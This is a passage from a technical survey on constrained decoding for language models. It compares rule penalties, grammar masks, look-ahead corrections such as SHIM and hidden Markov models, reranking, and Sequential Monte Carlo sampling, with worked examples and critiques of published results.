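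Graded scores are common in systems that combine neural networks with logic. *A Mathematical Framework, a Taxonomy of Modeling Paradigms* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) describes a general family of these systems, in which neural networks supply values to a symbolic part that measures how well those values fit the constraints.

If every value is 0 or 1, Su's formulas agree with ordinary logic. Between 0 and 1 they do not. All the formulas in this table are logically equivalent to A, but they get different scores when g(A) = 0.9 and g(B) = 0.5:

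| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.90 |
| A or A | 0.90 |
| A or (A and B) | 0.90 |
| A and A | 0.81 |
| A and (A or B) | 0.81 |

Stating condition A ten times, joined by "and", lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.35, so a long policy that repeats itself gets a larger penalty than a short one with the same meaning. Using the minimum for "and" would keep the score at 0.9, but it would no longer distinguish a text that narrowly misses one condition from one that narrowly misses five.

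The penalty also depends on how a developer groups the rules. If a text breaks both A and B completely, the single rule "A and B" gives a penalty of λ, the same as for breaking one of them. Two separate rules would give 2λ, in line with the sum of energies that Dai and Du use for "and". Replacing 1 − g with −log g would make the two penalties equal, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. But −log g is infinite when g is 0, so a completely broken rule would then act as a mask.

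A partial score such as 0.9 can make even a single rule favour a wrong answer. Su suggests measuring satisfaction by the similarity between the representations of a predicted molecule and a valid one. A correct molecule might score 0.9 because the model used an unusual name, while a wrong but closely related one scores 0.95. With λ = 5, the penalty multiplies the correct molecule's weight by exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and the wrong one's by exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78.

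The 0.9 might instead be the probability that the text satisfies the rule. The weight should then be the average over the two possibilities, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × exp(−5) ≈ 0.90, but the formula gives 0.61. As λ grows, the correct weight stays close to 0.9 while the formula's approaches zero, so a developer who sets a high λ would in effect ban a text that probably satisfies the rule. When a program can give a definite yes or no, as it can for the enzyme rule, there is no reason to use a graded value.

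### The evidence for MedRule-KG

Su tested the system on 90 tasks. Only the first rule family applied to 20 of them, only the second to another 20, both to 30 and neither to 20. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

| System | Exact match | Violations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 0.767 | 0.233 |
| With facts from the graph in the prompt | 0.900 | 0.133 |
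| With facts and verifier | 1.000 | 0.000 |

No row isolates the effect of changing token probabilities. Adding facts to the prompt raised the number of correct answers from 69 to 81, and the full system got all 90 right. Su had published the same scores, with identical confidence intervals, in the 2025 paper, where the system consisted only of the prompt and the verifier.

The perfect score is weak evidence of the model's ability. In the 2025 paper, the rules determined the correct answers and the verifier replaced every answer that disagreed with the rules, so a model that answered at random would also have scored 100%. The verifier in the 2026 paper likewise applies the kinds of rules that the tasks test. It could be useful in a hospital if the rules and facts are right, but a benchmark built from the rules cannot show that they are.

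In the only direct test of steering, Su removed the "controller" and exact match fell from 1.00 to 0.91. The controller both added reminders of the rules to the prompt and changed token probabilities, so the loss of either could have caused the drop. It is also unclear whether the verifier was running. If it was, it should have corrected the errors and kept the score at 1.00. Otherwise, its absence could explain the whole drop, since 0.91 corresponds to 82 correct answers, only one more than the system with facts in the prompt and no verifier.

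The running time raises another doubt. Su reports that the controller adds 2% to 3% to the computation, and decoding takes about 140 milliseconds per answer. The controller therefore takes roughly 3 or 4 milliseconds per answer, which leaves little time to evaluate the rules for many candidates at each token. Su does not give the number of candidates.

Some of the figures also conflict. The abstract reports 83.2% fewer violations than step-by-step reasoning alone, but the table implies reductions of 43% with facts in the prompt and 100% with the verifier. An accuracy of 0.95 on the 30 tasks that involve both rule families would require 28.5 correct answers. The 2025 paper attributes 12 false alarms to the system with facts in the prompt, but its table allows at most nine wrong answers.

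These problems do not show that the token formula fails. To test whether it helps, Su would have to keep the prompt fixed, switch off the verifier, and compare outputs with and without the token penalties, checking them against correct answers that were not derived from the rules.

### Ranking finished texts

Scoring is much easier when the text is complete, because the program can read whole sentences and evaluates the rules once per text instead of once per candidate token. The model writes several answers, and the program chooses the one with the best combination of quality and rule scores.

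Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* to predict what happens after an action in a simulated environment. Python functions score each possible outcome, and the program multiplies the outcome's probability by exp(γE), where E is the weighted sum of the scores. A negative E means the rules count against the outcome.

They also compared rule scores with an existing method that puts rules in the prompt. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, the small model Llama 3.2 1B chose the right outcome in 32.3% of cases. Rules in the prompt raised this to 38.3%, and rule scores raised it to 48.8%. After training on part of the data, the model reached 61.7% by itself, 59.5% with rules in the prompt and 68.3% with rule scores. But on a shopping simulation, the rules alone were right 83.4% of the time, and combining them with the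 untrained model lowered this to 80.9%.

The penalty used by Zhao and colleagues can act as a veto in practice, although they call it soft because it never reduces a probability to zero. They set γ to 1 plus the difference between the highest and lowest log-probabilities among the candidates. If "true" has a probability of 0.667 and "false" 0.333, γ is 1.69. A rule with weight 1 that gives "true" a score of −1 then reduces the 0.667 to 0.12, so "false" ranks higher. If "true" had a probability of 0.999, γ would rise to 7.9 and "false" would still rank higher. The model's confidence cannot outweigh such a rule unless another rule supports the same answer.

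Some rules concern only the whole text. A travel plan may consist of reasonable bookings that together cost $3,200 when the budget is $2,500. Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, ranked finished plans by

E = learned quality score + λ × constraint penalties,

where lower is better and each penalty grows with the size of the violation. Four open models wrote eight plans each, and the program selected the plan with the lowest energy. On TravelPlanner, a standard planning benchmark, this produced 53% fewer violations than Claude Opus 4.6. The program had an advantage, since its penalties measured the kinds of violation that the benchmark counts.

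Scoring individual steps can detect some such violations, although Manchingal and colleagues argue that it cannot. For a budget, a program can keep a running total and detect the booking that exceeds it. But by then the expensive flight is already in the text. If the program compares finished plans instead, it can reject the whole plan that contains the flight.

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, tested how much the weights matter. Their program discards every candidate that fails a hard check, such as code that does not run, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of softer scores, including a safety penalty. On 25 coding tasks, the combined score for correctness and security improved for all four models, by 0.013 to 0.120. Most of the benefit came from the hard checks and from having several candidates to compare. Equal weights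 did at least as well as weights chosen for each task in three of the four models, and removing the safety penalty changed none of the results. The candidates that passed the hard checks had such similar soft scores that new weights rarely changed which one ranked first.

The result was similar on 150 competitive programming problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder, programs selected by the full score passed 65.6% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 67.6% for programs ranked only by the share of available tests they passed. The full score did worse because it combined that share with weaker signals.

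The formula in the paper also probably contains a misprinted sign. It subtracts λ log c, where c is close to 0 for an unsafe candidate. The logarithm is then negative, so subtracting it raises the candidate's score, by 2.3 points when λ = 1 and c = 0.1. But Ramesh and Huang describe the term as a penalty, and in one robot task it led the program to a safer plan.

Ranking can only choose from what the model has written, so "if no sample is good, reranking cannot help" (*GrammarRL*, 2026). If the model answers the drug question correctly 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent answers is correct, and an 81% chance with 32. When every candidate fails, the program can send the model the list of failed checks and prompt it for a revision. Ramesh and Huang tested this with Qwen3-Coder, revising once per task and keeping the revision only if it scored higher. The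 combined score for correctness and security rose from 0.75 to 0.85.

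## Why token-by-token steering misses the intended distribution

Ranking compares finished texts, but masks and logit shifts must act while the text could still end in many ways. A token that breaks no rule can lead to a point where the model would almost certainly break one. A decoder that checks only the text so far does not penalize such a token, so its finished texts can follow a very different distribution from the one the same rule would produce if applied to whole texts.

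### One rule, two distributions

Let E(y) be the total penalty for a finished text, weights included. The whole-text target is

q*(y) = p(y) exp(−E(y)) / Z,

with a single Z for all texts. Dai and Du call a distribution of this form a residual energy-based model. Under a hard constraint, exp(−E(y)) is 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one, so valid texts keep their original proportions. A developer would get the same distribution by letting the model write freely and throwing away every invalid text.

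Local steering masks or shifts the logits and rescales the probabilities at each step, so every unfinished text has its own Z. For a mask, each Z is the feasible mass at that step, and a valid text's probability is p(y) divided by the product of these masses. Local steering gives the intended distribution only if this product is the same for all valid texts. The product is the same in the drug example because the mask removes as much probability on the way to `{"safe": true}` as on the way to `{"safe": false}`.

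### Five binary digits

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave an example in which the two distributions differ greatly. The output must be five binary digits, either 00000 or any of the 16 strings that start with 1. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, worked through it for a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step.

Each of the 32 possible strings has a base probability of 1/32. Since 17 of them are valid, the whole-text target gives each valid string a probability of 1/17, or 5.9%.

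A mask allows both digits at the first step because each can begin a valid string, so half of the outputs start with 0. The mask then forbids every 1 in these outputs, so they all become 00000. That string gets a probability of 1/2, and each of the other valid strings gets 1/32. The feasible mass is 1/2 at each of the last four steps of 00000 and 1 everywhere else, so masking multiplies the probability of 00000 by 16 and leaves the other valid strings unchanged. All the probability of the 15 invalid strings goes to 00000 because it is the only valid string that starts with 0, as they do.

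Park and colleagues observed this in Mixtral-8x7B. They prompted it for a binary string that ends in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. When they also masked the tokens that would break the five-digit grammar, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because the mask so often led the model to produce 00000.

### A soft penalty has the same defect

Suppose the decoder uses a penalty of λ = 3 instead of a mask and applies it once, at the first digit that makes the string invalid. The penalty multiplies that token's weight by e⁻³ ≈ 0.0498.

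In the whole-text target, each of the 17 valid strings has weight 1 and each of the 15 invalid strings has weight 0.0498. The weights add up to 17 + 15 × 0.0498 = 17.75, so the probability of 00000 is 1/17.75 = 0.056. The total probability of the invalid strings is 0.747/17.75 = 4.2%.

With local steering, the first digit is again 0 half the time, since neither digit breaks the rule yet. After that, each further 0 competes with a penalised 1 and wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.0498) = 0.953. Hence

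P(00000) = 0.5 × 0.953⁴ ≈ 0.41.

The rest of that half, 0.5 − 0.412 = 8.8%, consists of invalid strings. Once a string is invalid, the penalty cancels and no longer affects which token the model writes next.

| Weight λ | 00000, local | 00000, target | Invalid, local | Invalid, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 4.4% | 35.7% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
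| Infinite (a mask) | 50.0% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who used Bayes' theorem to set λ = 3 from the rule's reliability would get twice as many violations as intended. Raising λ to 3.8 would reduce violations to 4.2% but raise the probability of 00000 to 46%, so no single weight gives the intended value for both.

The invalid strings also come out in the wrong proportions. Both 01000 and 00001 break the rule once, and they are equally likely under the target distribution. Under local steering, 00001 is about seven times as likely as 01000. At each position, the penalty moves probability from the invalid digit to the valid one, which shifts violations toward the end of the string.

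### The exact correction

The target itself determines how a decoder should choose each token. Let x be the text so far, p(x) the probability that a text from the unmodified model begins with x, and h(x) the average of exp(−E(y)) over all the ways the model might finish x without steering. The target probability of all texts that begin with x is then p(x)h(x)/Z. The probability of the next token v is the share of these texts that continue with v:

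q*(v | x) = p(xv)h(xv) / (p(x)h(x)) = p(v | x) × h(xv)/h(x).

The factor h(x) is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The decoder has to multiply each token's probability by h(xv), which means adding log h(xv) to its logit. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) identifies this rule as a Doob h-transform, which Joseph Doob used in the 1950s for random processes conditioned on where they end up.

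In the example with λ = 3, h is 1 after an opening 1, because every continuation is valid. After an opening 0, one of the 16 continuations is valid and the other 15 are penalised, so h = (1 + 15 × 0.0498)/16 = 0.109. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability 0.109/1.109 = 9.8%, not 50%. After a 0, the second digit should be another 0 with probability 77%, but local steering makes it 95%. The correct probability is lower because the model would probably still break the rule after writing 00.

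For a hard constraint, h(xv) is the token's future validity, the probability that the model would produce a valid text if it continued from xv without the constraint. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality. A first token of 1 has a future validity of 1, and a first token of 0 has 1/16. The correction lowers the logit of 0 by log 16 ≈ 2.77, which changes the odds of 0 against 1 from 1:1 to 1:16 and gives 00000 its intended probability of 1/17.

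The exact correction to a mask is thus a logit shift. Tokens with a future validity of zero get a shift of minus infinity, which masks them, and the others get finite shifts. Masking alone replaces every future validity above zero with 1. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking alone is exact at a given step only if all allowed tokens have the same future validity.

Local steering with penalties is likewise exact if the penalties still to come have the same expected effect after every candidate. The earlier penalty on "true" needed no correction because the field was the last real choice in the reply, so no further penalty could follow either answer. The FUDGE classifiers of Yang and Klein estimate h.

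### The gap in real models

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the five-digit example with a mask, it is 1/2 − 1/17 ≈ 0.44.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, computed this distance for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on sets of valid outputs small enough to list in full. On five kinds of JSON object, the distance between masking and the target ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Some individual outputs were off by a large factor:

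| Number of valid objects | Distance | Output | With mask | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | Status "error" | 27% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.42 | Type "b" | 43.8% | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.24 | Flag true, code 000 | 12.1% | 1.0% |

The grammar permitted only one spelling of each object, including the spaces. Some of the differences in future validity may therefore reflect how the model tends to lay out JSON, and the gap could be smaller with a grammar that allowed flexible spacing.

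The largest distance, 0.996, came from strings of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. This figure overstates the problem because Qwen3-8B almost never completes such a string without the mask. In a repeat of the test, nearly all of the target distribution fell on the empty string, which counts as balanced, whereas the mask made the model write brackets. With a toy model that was more likely to write brackets, the distance was 0.42. The masked strings were too long, averaging 5.9 characters compared with 2.8 in the target, and too deeply nested.

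Masking can also miss the target distribution when the constraint has no nested structure. Nie and colleagues tested strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, using a model that writes 1 with probability 0.7 at each step. A simple counter can enforce that limit, but the masked model uses up its ones too early and then has to fill the rest of the string with zeros. The distance between its output distribution and the target was 0.91. The masked model writes 1 as the first digit with probability 0.7, compared with 0.48 in the target.

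Many production systems speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. This does not change the gap between the masked and intended distributions, because the check reproduces the distribution the decoder is set to sample from, which is the masked one. In 33 test settings, the outputs matched the masked distribution to within 0.007.

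### Why nobody computes it exactly

In the five-digit example, the future validity after an opening 0 is 1/16 because one of 16 continuations is valid. Computing it means counting valid continuations. Nie and colleagues prove that for context-free grammars in general this computation is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even if the model picks every token independently of the others.

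A program can handle a grammar one rule at a time. But a language model's probability for a token can depend on every earlier token, so Park and colleagues found no comparable way to break up the calculation. In general, a program would have to run the model on every possible continuation.

Exact correction is possible when the valid outputs are few enough to list. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on every prefix of the valid JSON objects, then worked backwards from the complete objects to calculate each prefix's future validity. This reduced the distance from the intended distribution to zero, apart from rounding error. In a test with speculative decoding on four kinds of object, the correction reduced the average distance from 0.35 to 0.02 and lowered speed from 92 to 81 tokens per second. Because future validity depends on the prompt, the model has to score the whole list again for each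 new prompt. For a list of 24 objects, a developer could just as well score each complete object once and draw one in proportion to the scores.

All other methods estimate the look-ahead term. Nie and colleagues also show how accurate an estimate has to be. Suppose it is wrong by at most δ for every allowed token, and the average future validity of those tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities, is m. If δ is smaller than m, the distance from the target at that step is at most

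δ / (m − δ).

With m = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.11. But in Nie and colleagues' toy tests on JSON, m was around 0.07 for some schemas. At this m, the same error gives a bound of 2.5, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, the estimate must be accurate to within about 0.006.

The distance at each step depends on the relative error of the estimates. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, the factor cancels. If each is within 10% of the true value, the distance is at most 0.11, however small the values are.

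Alpay and Senturk give a bound for a mask that uses no estimate of future validity. If the largest future validity among the allowed tokens is Γ times the smallest, the mask's distance from the target at that step is at most √(½ log Γ). This bound is small when Γ is close to 1, but it allows any distance once Γ exceeds about 7.4, as in the five-digit example, where Γ is 16.

### Learning from forbidden tokens

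Park and colleagues call the task of sampling valid texts in their original proportions grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, learns future validity from the texts it has already produced. It starts as an ordinary mask, and after each text it looks up the probability the model gave to forbidden tokens at each step. Suppose its first output is 00000. At each of the last four steps, the model gave half the probability to a forbidden 1, so the future validity after the opening 0 is 1/2⁴ = 1/16. ASAp uses that value from the next output onwards.

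One output is enough here because only one valid string starts with 0. Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp has to discover the forbidden tokens on each. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability and slows down when there are many. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging.

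### Looking one step ahead

An estimate that takes less computation looks only one token past each candidate. The program adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar would allow immediately after the candidate. In the five-digit example, an opening 0 gets an estimate of 1/2 because only another 0 may follow it, while an opening 1 gets an estimate of 1 because either digit may follow. Weighting the candidates by these estimates lowers the probability of 00000 from 1/2 to 1/3. Looking two steps ahead would lower it to 1/5, three steps to 1/9, and four steps to the correct 1/17.

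The model would have to run once per candidate to supply these probabilities. Nie and colleagues avoid these extra runs by reusing the probabilities already computed for the current position, as if adding v did not change the probabilities for the next token. In the toy bracket test, this lowered the distance from 0.42 to 0.36 and slowed generation by less than 1%. Running the model for each candidate lowered the distance to 0.29.

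The shortcut fails when one token changes everything that follows, as the choice of a field's value often does. In toy tests on four JSON schemas, it nearly eliminated the gap from the intended distribution for one schema and widened it for the other three. With Qwen3-8B on 14 other schemas, it raised the average gap from 0.51 to 0.55.

A decoder could also have the model complete the text several times after each candidate token and count the valid completions. With eight completions per candidate, the distance in the bracket test fell to 0.02, but each token then needed 86 runs of the model.

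### SHIM: predicting validity from the parser's state

Özgü and colleagues replaced these trial runs with a small trained predictor, SHIM. In an engine that enforces a grammar, the parser already tracks the position in the grammar, and the lexer, which groups characters into the grammar's words, tracks how much of the current word the model has written. Suppose the text ends in "bv" and the grammar has three operators that start this way: "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". The parser's position doesn't change until the word is complete, but the lexer has already narrowed the possibilities to three.

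SHIM predicts future validity from these two states and the candidate token. To train it for one grammar, Özgü and colleagues:

1. Let the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask.
2. Ran each text through the parser and recorded both states and the chosen token at every step.
3. Labelled every step of a text "valid" or "invalid", depending on whether the finished text followed the grammar.
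4. Fitted a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict the label, which took at most five minutes.

During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each token that the mask allows. The mask still excludes all other tokens, so the output follows the grammar as reliably as it would with the mask alone.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. They measured the KL divergence from the target and the time per output:

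| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |

Both versions of SHIM came four to five times closer to the target than the mask did. The logistic regression version ran faster than the mask alone, probably because its outputs were shorter. Across all the tests, SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. ASAp did worse than the mask alone, perhaps because after only 100 samples it had lowered its estimates for the branches it had visited but still treated the rest as certain to be valid.

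With logistic regression, SHIM came closer to the target than the mask did on three database queries, but moved further away on a fourth, the only one that joined two tables.

Özgü and colleagues' measure of divergence may also miss part of the problem, because it compares the methods only on valid texts that the model produced without a mask. In Park and colleagues' Mixtral example, the model would hardly ever write exactly 00000 without a mask, so the comparison would leave out the string that masking produces too often.

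SHIM also can't learn if none of the 1,000 free texts is valid, as would happen with Qwen3-8B and balanced brackets, and it needs new training for each grammar and model. Nie and colleagues trained one predictor on some JSON schemas and applied it to others, but with Qwen3-8B the average distance on the new schemas fell only from 0.547 to 0.525.

### A simpler model that can count ahead

Exact look-ahead is infeasible for a language model because each token may depend on all the text before it. But a hidden Markov model moves among a fixed number of hidden states, emitting one token from each, and its future output depends only on its current state. Ctrl-G (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a hidden Markov model to approximate the language model and computes the look-ahead term exactly for that approximation.

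The constraint has to be a finite automaton. A hidden state and an automaton state together determine the probability that the imitation will end up with a valid text in the tokens that remain. The program fills in a table of these probabilities from the end:

1. With no tokens left, the probability is 1 if the automaton is in a final state and 0 otherwise.
2. With one token left, it is the average of those values over the tokens the imitation might write.
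3. The program repeats this step back to the beginning of the text.

During generation, the decoder works out which hidden states are likely given the text so far, and looks up the look-ahead term for each candidate. The language model still supplies the token probabilities, so the imitation only has to predict well whether texts will be valid.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to nondeterministic automata, in which one character may lead to several states at once. These automata can be far smaller than deterministic ones. For one set of SQL rules, the nondeterministic automaton had about 8,000 states, compared with 57,000 for the deterministic automaton that Ctrl-G needs. Neither method can directly handle a general context-free grammar.

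Their table also helps the model finish its output within the length limit. An ordinary mask ignores how long the shortest valid ending is, so a model can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote JSON function calls with a 128-token limit, about 5% of the outputs under an ordinary mask were invalid. Like TRIDENT, Dang and colleagues' program also rules out tokens that leave too little room for a valid ending, and all its outputs were valid. This check needs only the automaton. Generation took 1.10 times as long with the check as without any constraint, and 1.08 times as long with an ordinary mask.

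The hidden Markov model requires much more computation. Generation took 3.1 times as long as without a constraint when the model had 1,024 hidden states, and 10.2 times as long when it had 16,384. Training it first required two million texts sampled from the language model, although this took only a few hours on one graphics processor.

*GrammarRL* instead trains the language model, using rewards computed from the model's own probabilities. This training improved greedy decoding under a mask by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks, but a developer has to repeat it whenever the grammar changes.

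### When the gap matters

The gap matters most when someone relies on how often each output appears. Suppose a monitoring tool samples a status from Qwen3-8B 100 times and uses the share of "error" replies as the model's estimate of the risk. With the mask, that estimate would be 27% instead of 9%, even though every reply is valid JSON. Synthetic patient records would have the same problem, with some combinations of values appearing far too often.

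The mismatch also matters when a program generates many candidates and picks the best. Suppose that in the five-digit example only 10101 is a good answer. Its probability is 1/17 under the target distribution but 1/32 under the mask, where half of all candidates are 00000. The chance that ten candidates include 10101 is 45% under the target distribution and 27% under the mask.

The case for correction is weaker for a single answer. Greedy decoding can have the same problem, since it would write 00000 under the mask if an opening 0 were slightly more probable than an opening 1. But matching the target does not guarantee a correct answer. In the earlier mathematics example, the model was right in 30% of the cases where it wrote a JSON object immediately. The target consists of those cases, so its accuracy is 30%, the same as with the mask. The better answers were in prose, which both the target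 and the mask exclude.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, asking for a format reduced accuracy more than masking did, so a better decoder could recover only the smaller part of the loss. They were disputing research on grammar-aligned decoding, which had treated the mask's distortion as the main reason structured output is less accurate.

Exact correction can even make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer, "true", a probability of 0.6 and "false" a probability of 0.3, so the odds under the mask are two to one for "true". The model closes the JSON object 90% of the time after "true" but only 30% of the time after "false", because it usually adds an explanation of the danger, and the schema has no field for one. The target distribution therefore weights "true" at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "false" at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which raises the odds to six to one. These odds correctly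 reflect the model's distribution over valid texts, which excludes most of the texts where it answers "false".

Dang and colleagues measured accuracy as well as validity. They combined each method with a particle sampler, which develops several drafts in parallel and corrects the remaining bias. With 16 drafts, look-ahead from the largest hidden Markov model raised the share of correct function calls from 69.7% to 71.6%. Part of this gain came from calls that the ordinary mask had left unfinished. On 500 database questions, the score with eight drafts was 69.1% with look-ahead and 67.2% without, a difference that could be chance. With a single draft, where the sampler corrects nothing, look-ahead lowered the score from 59.8% to 56.2%.

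## Sampling whole texts in proportion to their energy

A finished text needs no look-ahead term because nothing remains to be written. A program can therefore let the model write complete texts and use the energy to decide which to keep. In the simplest version, the kept texts follow the whole-text target exactly, even though the program never computes Z or future validity.

### Rejection sampling

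Under a hard constraint, the program lets the model write freely, throws the text away if it is invalid, and starts again. If the model writes a valid text with probability V, this takes 1/V attempts on average. In the five-digit example, 17 of the 32 equally likely strings are valid, so the average is 32/17, or about 1.9.

For a soft energy, the program keeps a finished text y with probability exp(−E(y)). A single attempt produces and keeps y with probability p(y) exp(−E(y)), which is Z times the target probability. The program needs 1/Z attempts on average to keep one text.

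Suppose the hospital's model answers in prose and calls the two drugs safe in two replies out of three. With λ = 2, the program keeps 13.5% of the replies that call them safe and all of the others. Among the kept replies, 21.3% call the pair safe, the same share as when the decoder shifted the logit of "true". The rule checker now processes whole sentences, so it handles "not safe" correctly. Z is 0.424, so the program needs an average of 2.4 attempts for each reply it keeps.

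The energy must not be negative, because exp(−E) would then exceed 1. A developer who knows the lowest possible energy can subtract it from every energy, which removes the negative values and leaves the target unchanged. For the smooth "or", whose lowest energy is −0.69, this means adding 0.69. The method cannot be used if the energy has no lower limit.

The number of attempts needed to get a valid text rises steeply with length. If a text has 20 places where the model breaks a rule one time in five, only 1.2% of texts are valid, so the program needs 87 attempts on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports an even lower rate in practice. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote test files for the database program SQLite, two of 500 followed the required grammar, or about one in every 250 attempts.

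### Weighting the texts a mask produces

Decoding with a mask nearly always produces valid texts, but in the wrong proportions. Importance sampling corrects the proportions afterwards. The program generates several texts with the mask and weights each by p(y) exp(−E(y)) divided by the probability of the masked decoder generating it. The program then picks one text at random in proportion to the weights. When the mask is the only constraint, the weight is the product of the feasible masses, which the decoder has already computed.

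In the five-digit example, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and every other valid string has a weight of 1. The chance that the program returns 00000 depends on how many texts it generates:

| Texts generated | Probability of 00000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 27.9% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 7.2% |
| Limit | 5.9% |

With only one text, the weight has no effect because there are no other texts to choose from. The result approaches the target distribution only as the number of texts grows. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that produces the texts.

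### Sequential Monte Carlo, one round at a time

Importance sampling also wastes work, because it finishes every text before comparing any of them. Sequential Monte Carlo instead develops several partial texts, called particles, side by side, dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones as it goes.

Suppose the hospital's model is writing a database query. A mask enforces the grammar of SQL, and a slower program checks whether the named columns exist, with a penalty of λ = 2 for each one that does not. Three partial queries, A, B and C, start with a weight of 1. One round has three steps:

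1. Extend. The model adds a token to each query under the mask. The feasible masses at this step are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C.
2. Reweight. The program multiplies each weight by the feasible mass and by exp(−ΔE), where ΔE is the change in the query's energy. Query A has just named a column that does not exist, so its factor is e⁻² ≈ 0.135.
3. Resample. The program draws three queries, with replacement, in proportion to the new weights.

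| Query | Feasible mass | Rule factor | New weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 10.9% |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 | 71.3% |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 17.8% |

Suppose the draws are B, B and C. Query A disappears, and the two copies of B can continue differently. Each of the three gets the average weight, 1.122/3 = 0.374, and the next round begins.

C loses weight, although it breaks no rule, because the model gave 80% of its probability to tokens that the grammar forbids at that point. A plain mask would rescale the remaining 20% and continue without penalizing C.

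Because the rule factor uses the change in energy, a violation counts once, when it appears, and a later repair cancels it. The product of these factors over the whole text is exp(−E(y)). The scores of unfinished queries therefore affect which particles survive, but not the distribution that the method approaches as the number of particles grows. An infinite energy sets a particle's weight to zero permanently, so the program may assign one only if no continuation could repair the text.

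Resampling also reduces variety, since copies share everything written so far. Loula and colleagues therefore resample only when a few particles hold most of the weight. They measure this by (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of particles when all weights are equal. It is 1.8 in the example. They give a third of the number of particles as a possible threshold, and with it the program would keep A, B and C with their unequal weights for another round.

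### What each part contributes

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles on four tasks, each with a semantic check that was too slow to run on the whole vocabulary:

- For goal inference, the model had to state a robot's goal in a planning language. The check simulated a known plan and compared the result with the goal written so far.
- For molecules, it had to write a new drug-like compound in a chemical notation, and a validator checked the unfinished formula.
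- For data science, it wrote Python code, and the check ran the finished statements on a test case and looked for errors.
- For database questions, it wrote SQL, and the check tested whether each column belonged to a table in the query.

The data science task used Llama 3 70B without a grammar mask because the model rarely made syntax errors. The other tasks used models with 8 billion parameters. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

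| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and semantic check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, weights and semantic check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
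| All of these with resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the mask's proportions helped only a little, raising the SQL score by 0.038 and making no significant difference to goals. The semantic checks and resampling account for most of the gains, although on SQL neither added much once the weights were applied. Loula and colleagues suggest that a mask distorts these tasks less than it distorts ordinary prose.

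Five particles with resampling matched or outperformed 50 without it on three of the tasks. The semantic checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because they often needed to run only at the end of a statement or clause.

The data science result depends on having a test case to run during generation, and the benchmark grades programs with the same test cases. All four checks return either yes or no, so these experiments do not show how well the method works with graded energies, which it also accepts.

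### Checking two or three tokens instead of 128,000

Sequential Monte Carlo still needs a feasible mass at every step, and computing it means checking every token in the vocabulary. A compiled grammar engine does this in microseconds, but running a rule written in ordinary Python on every token may take far too long.

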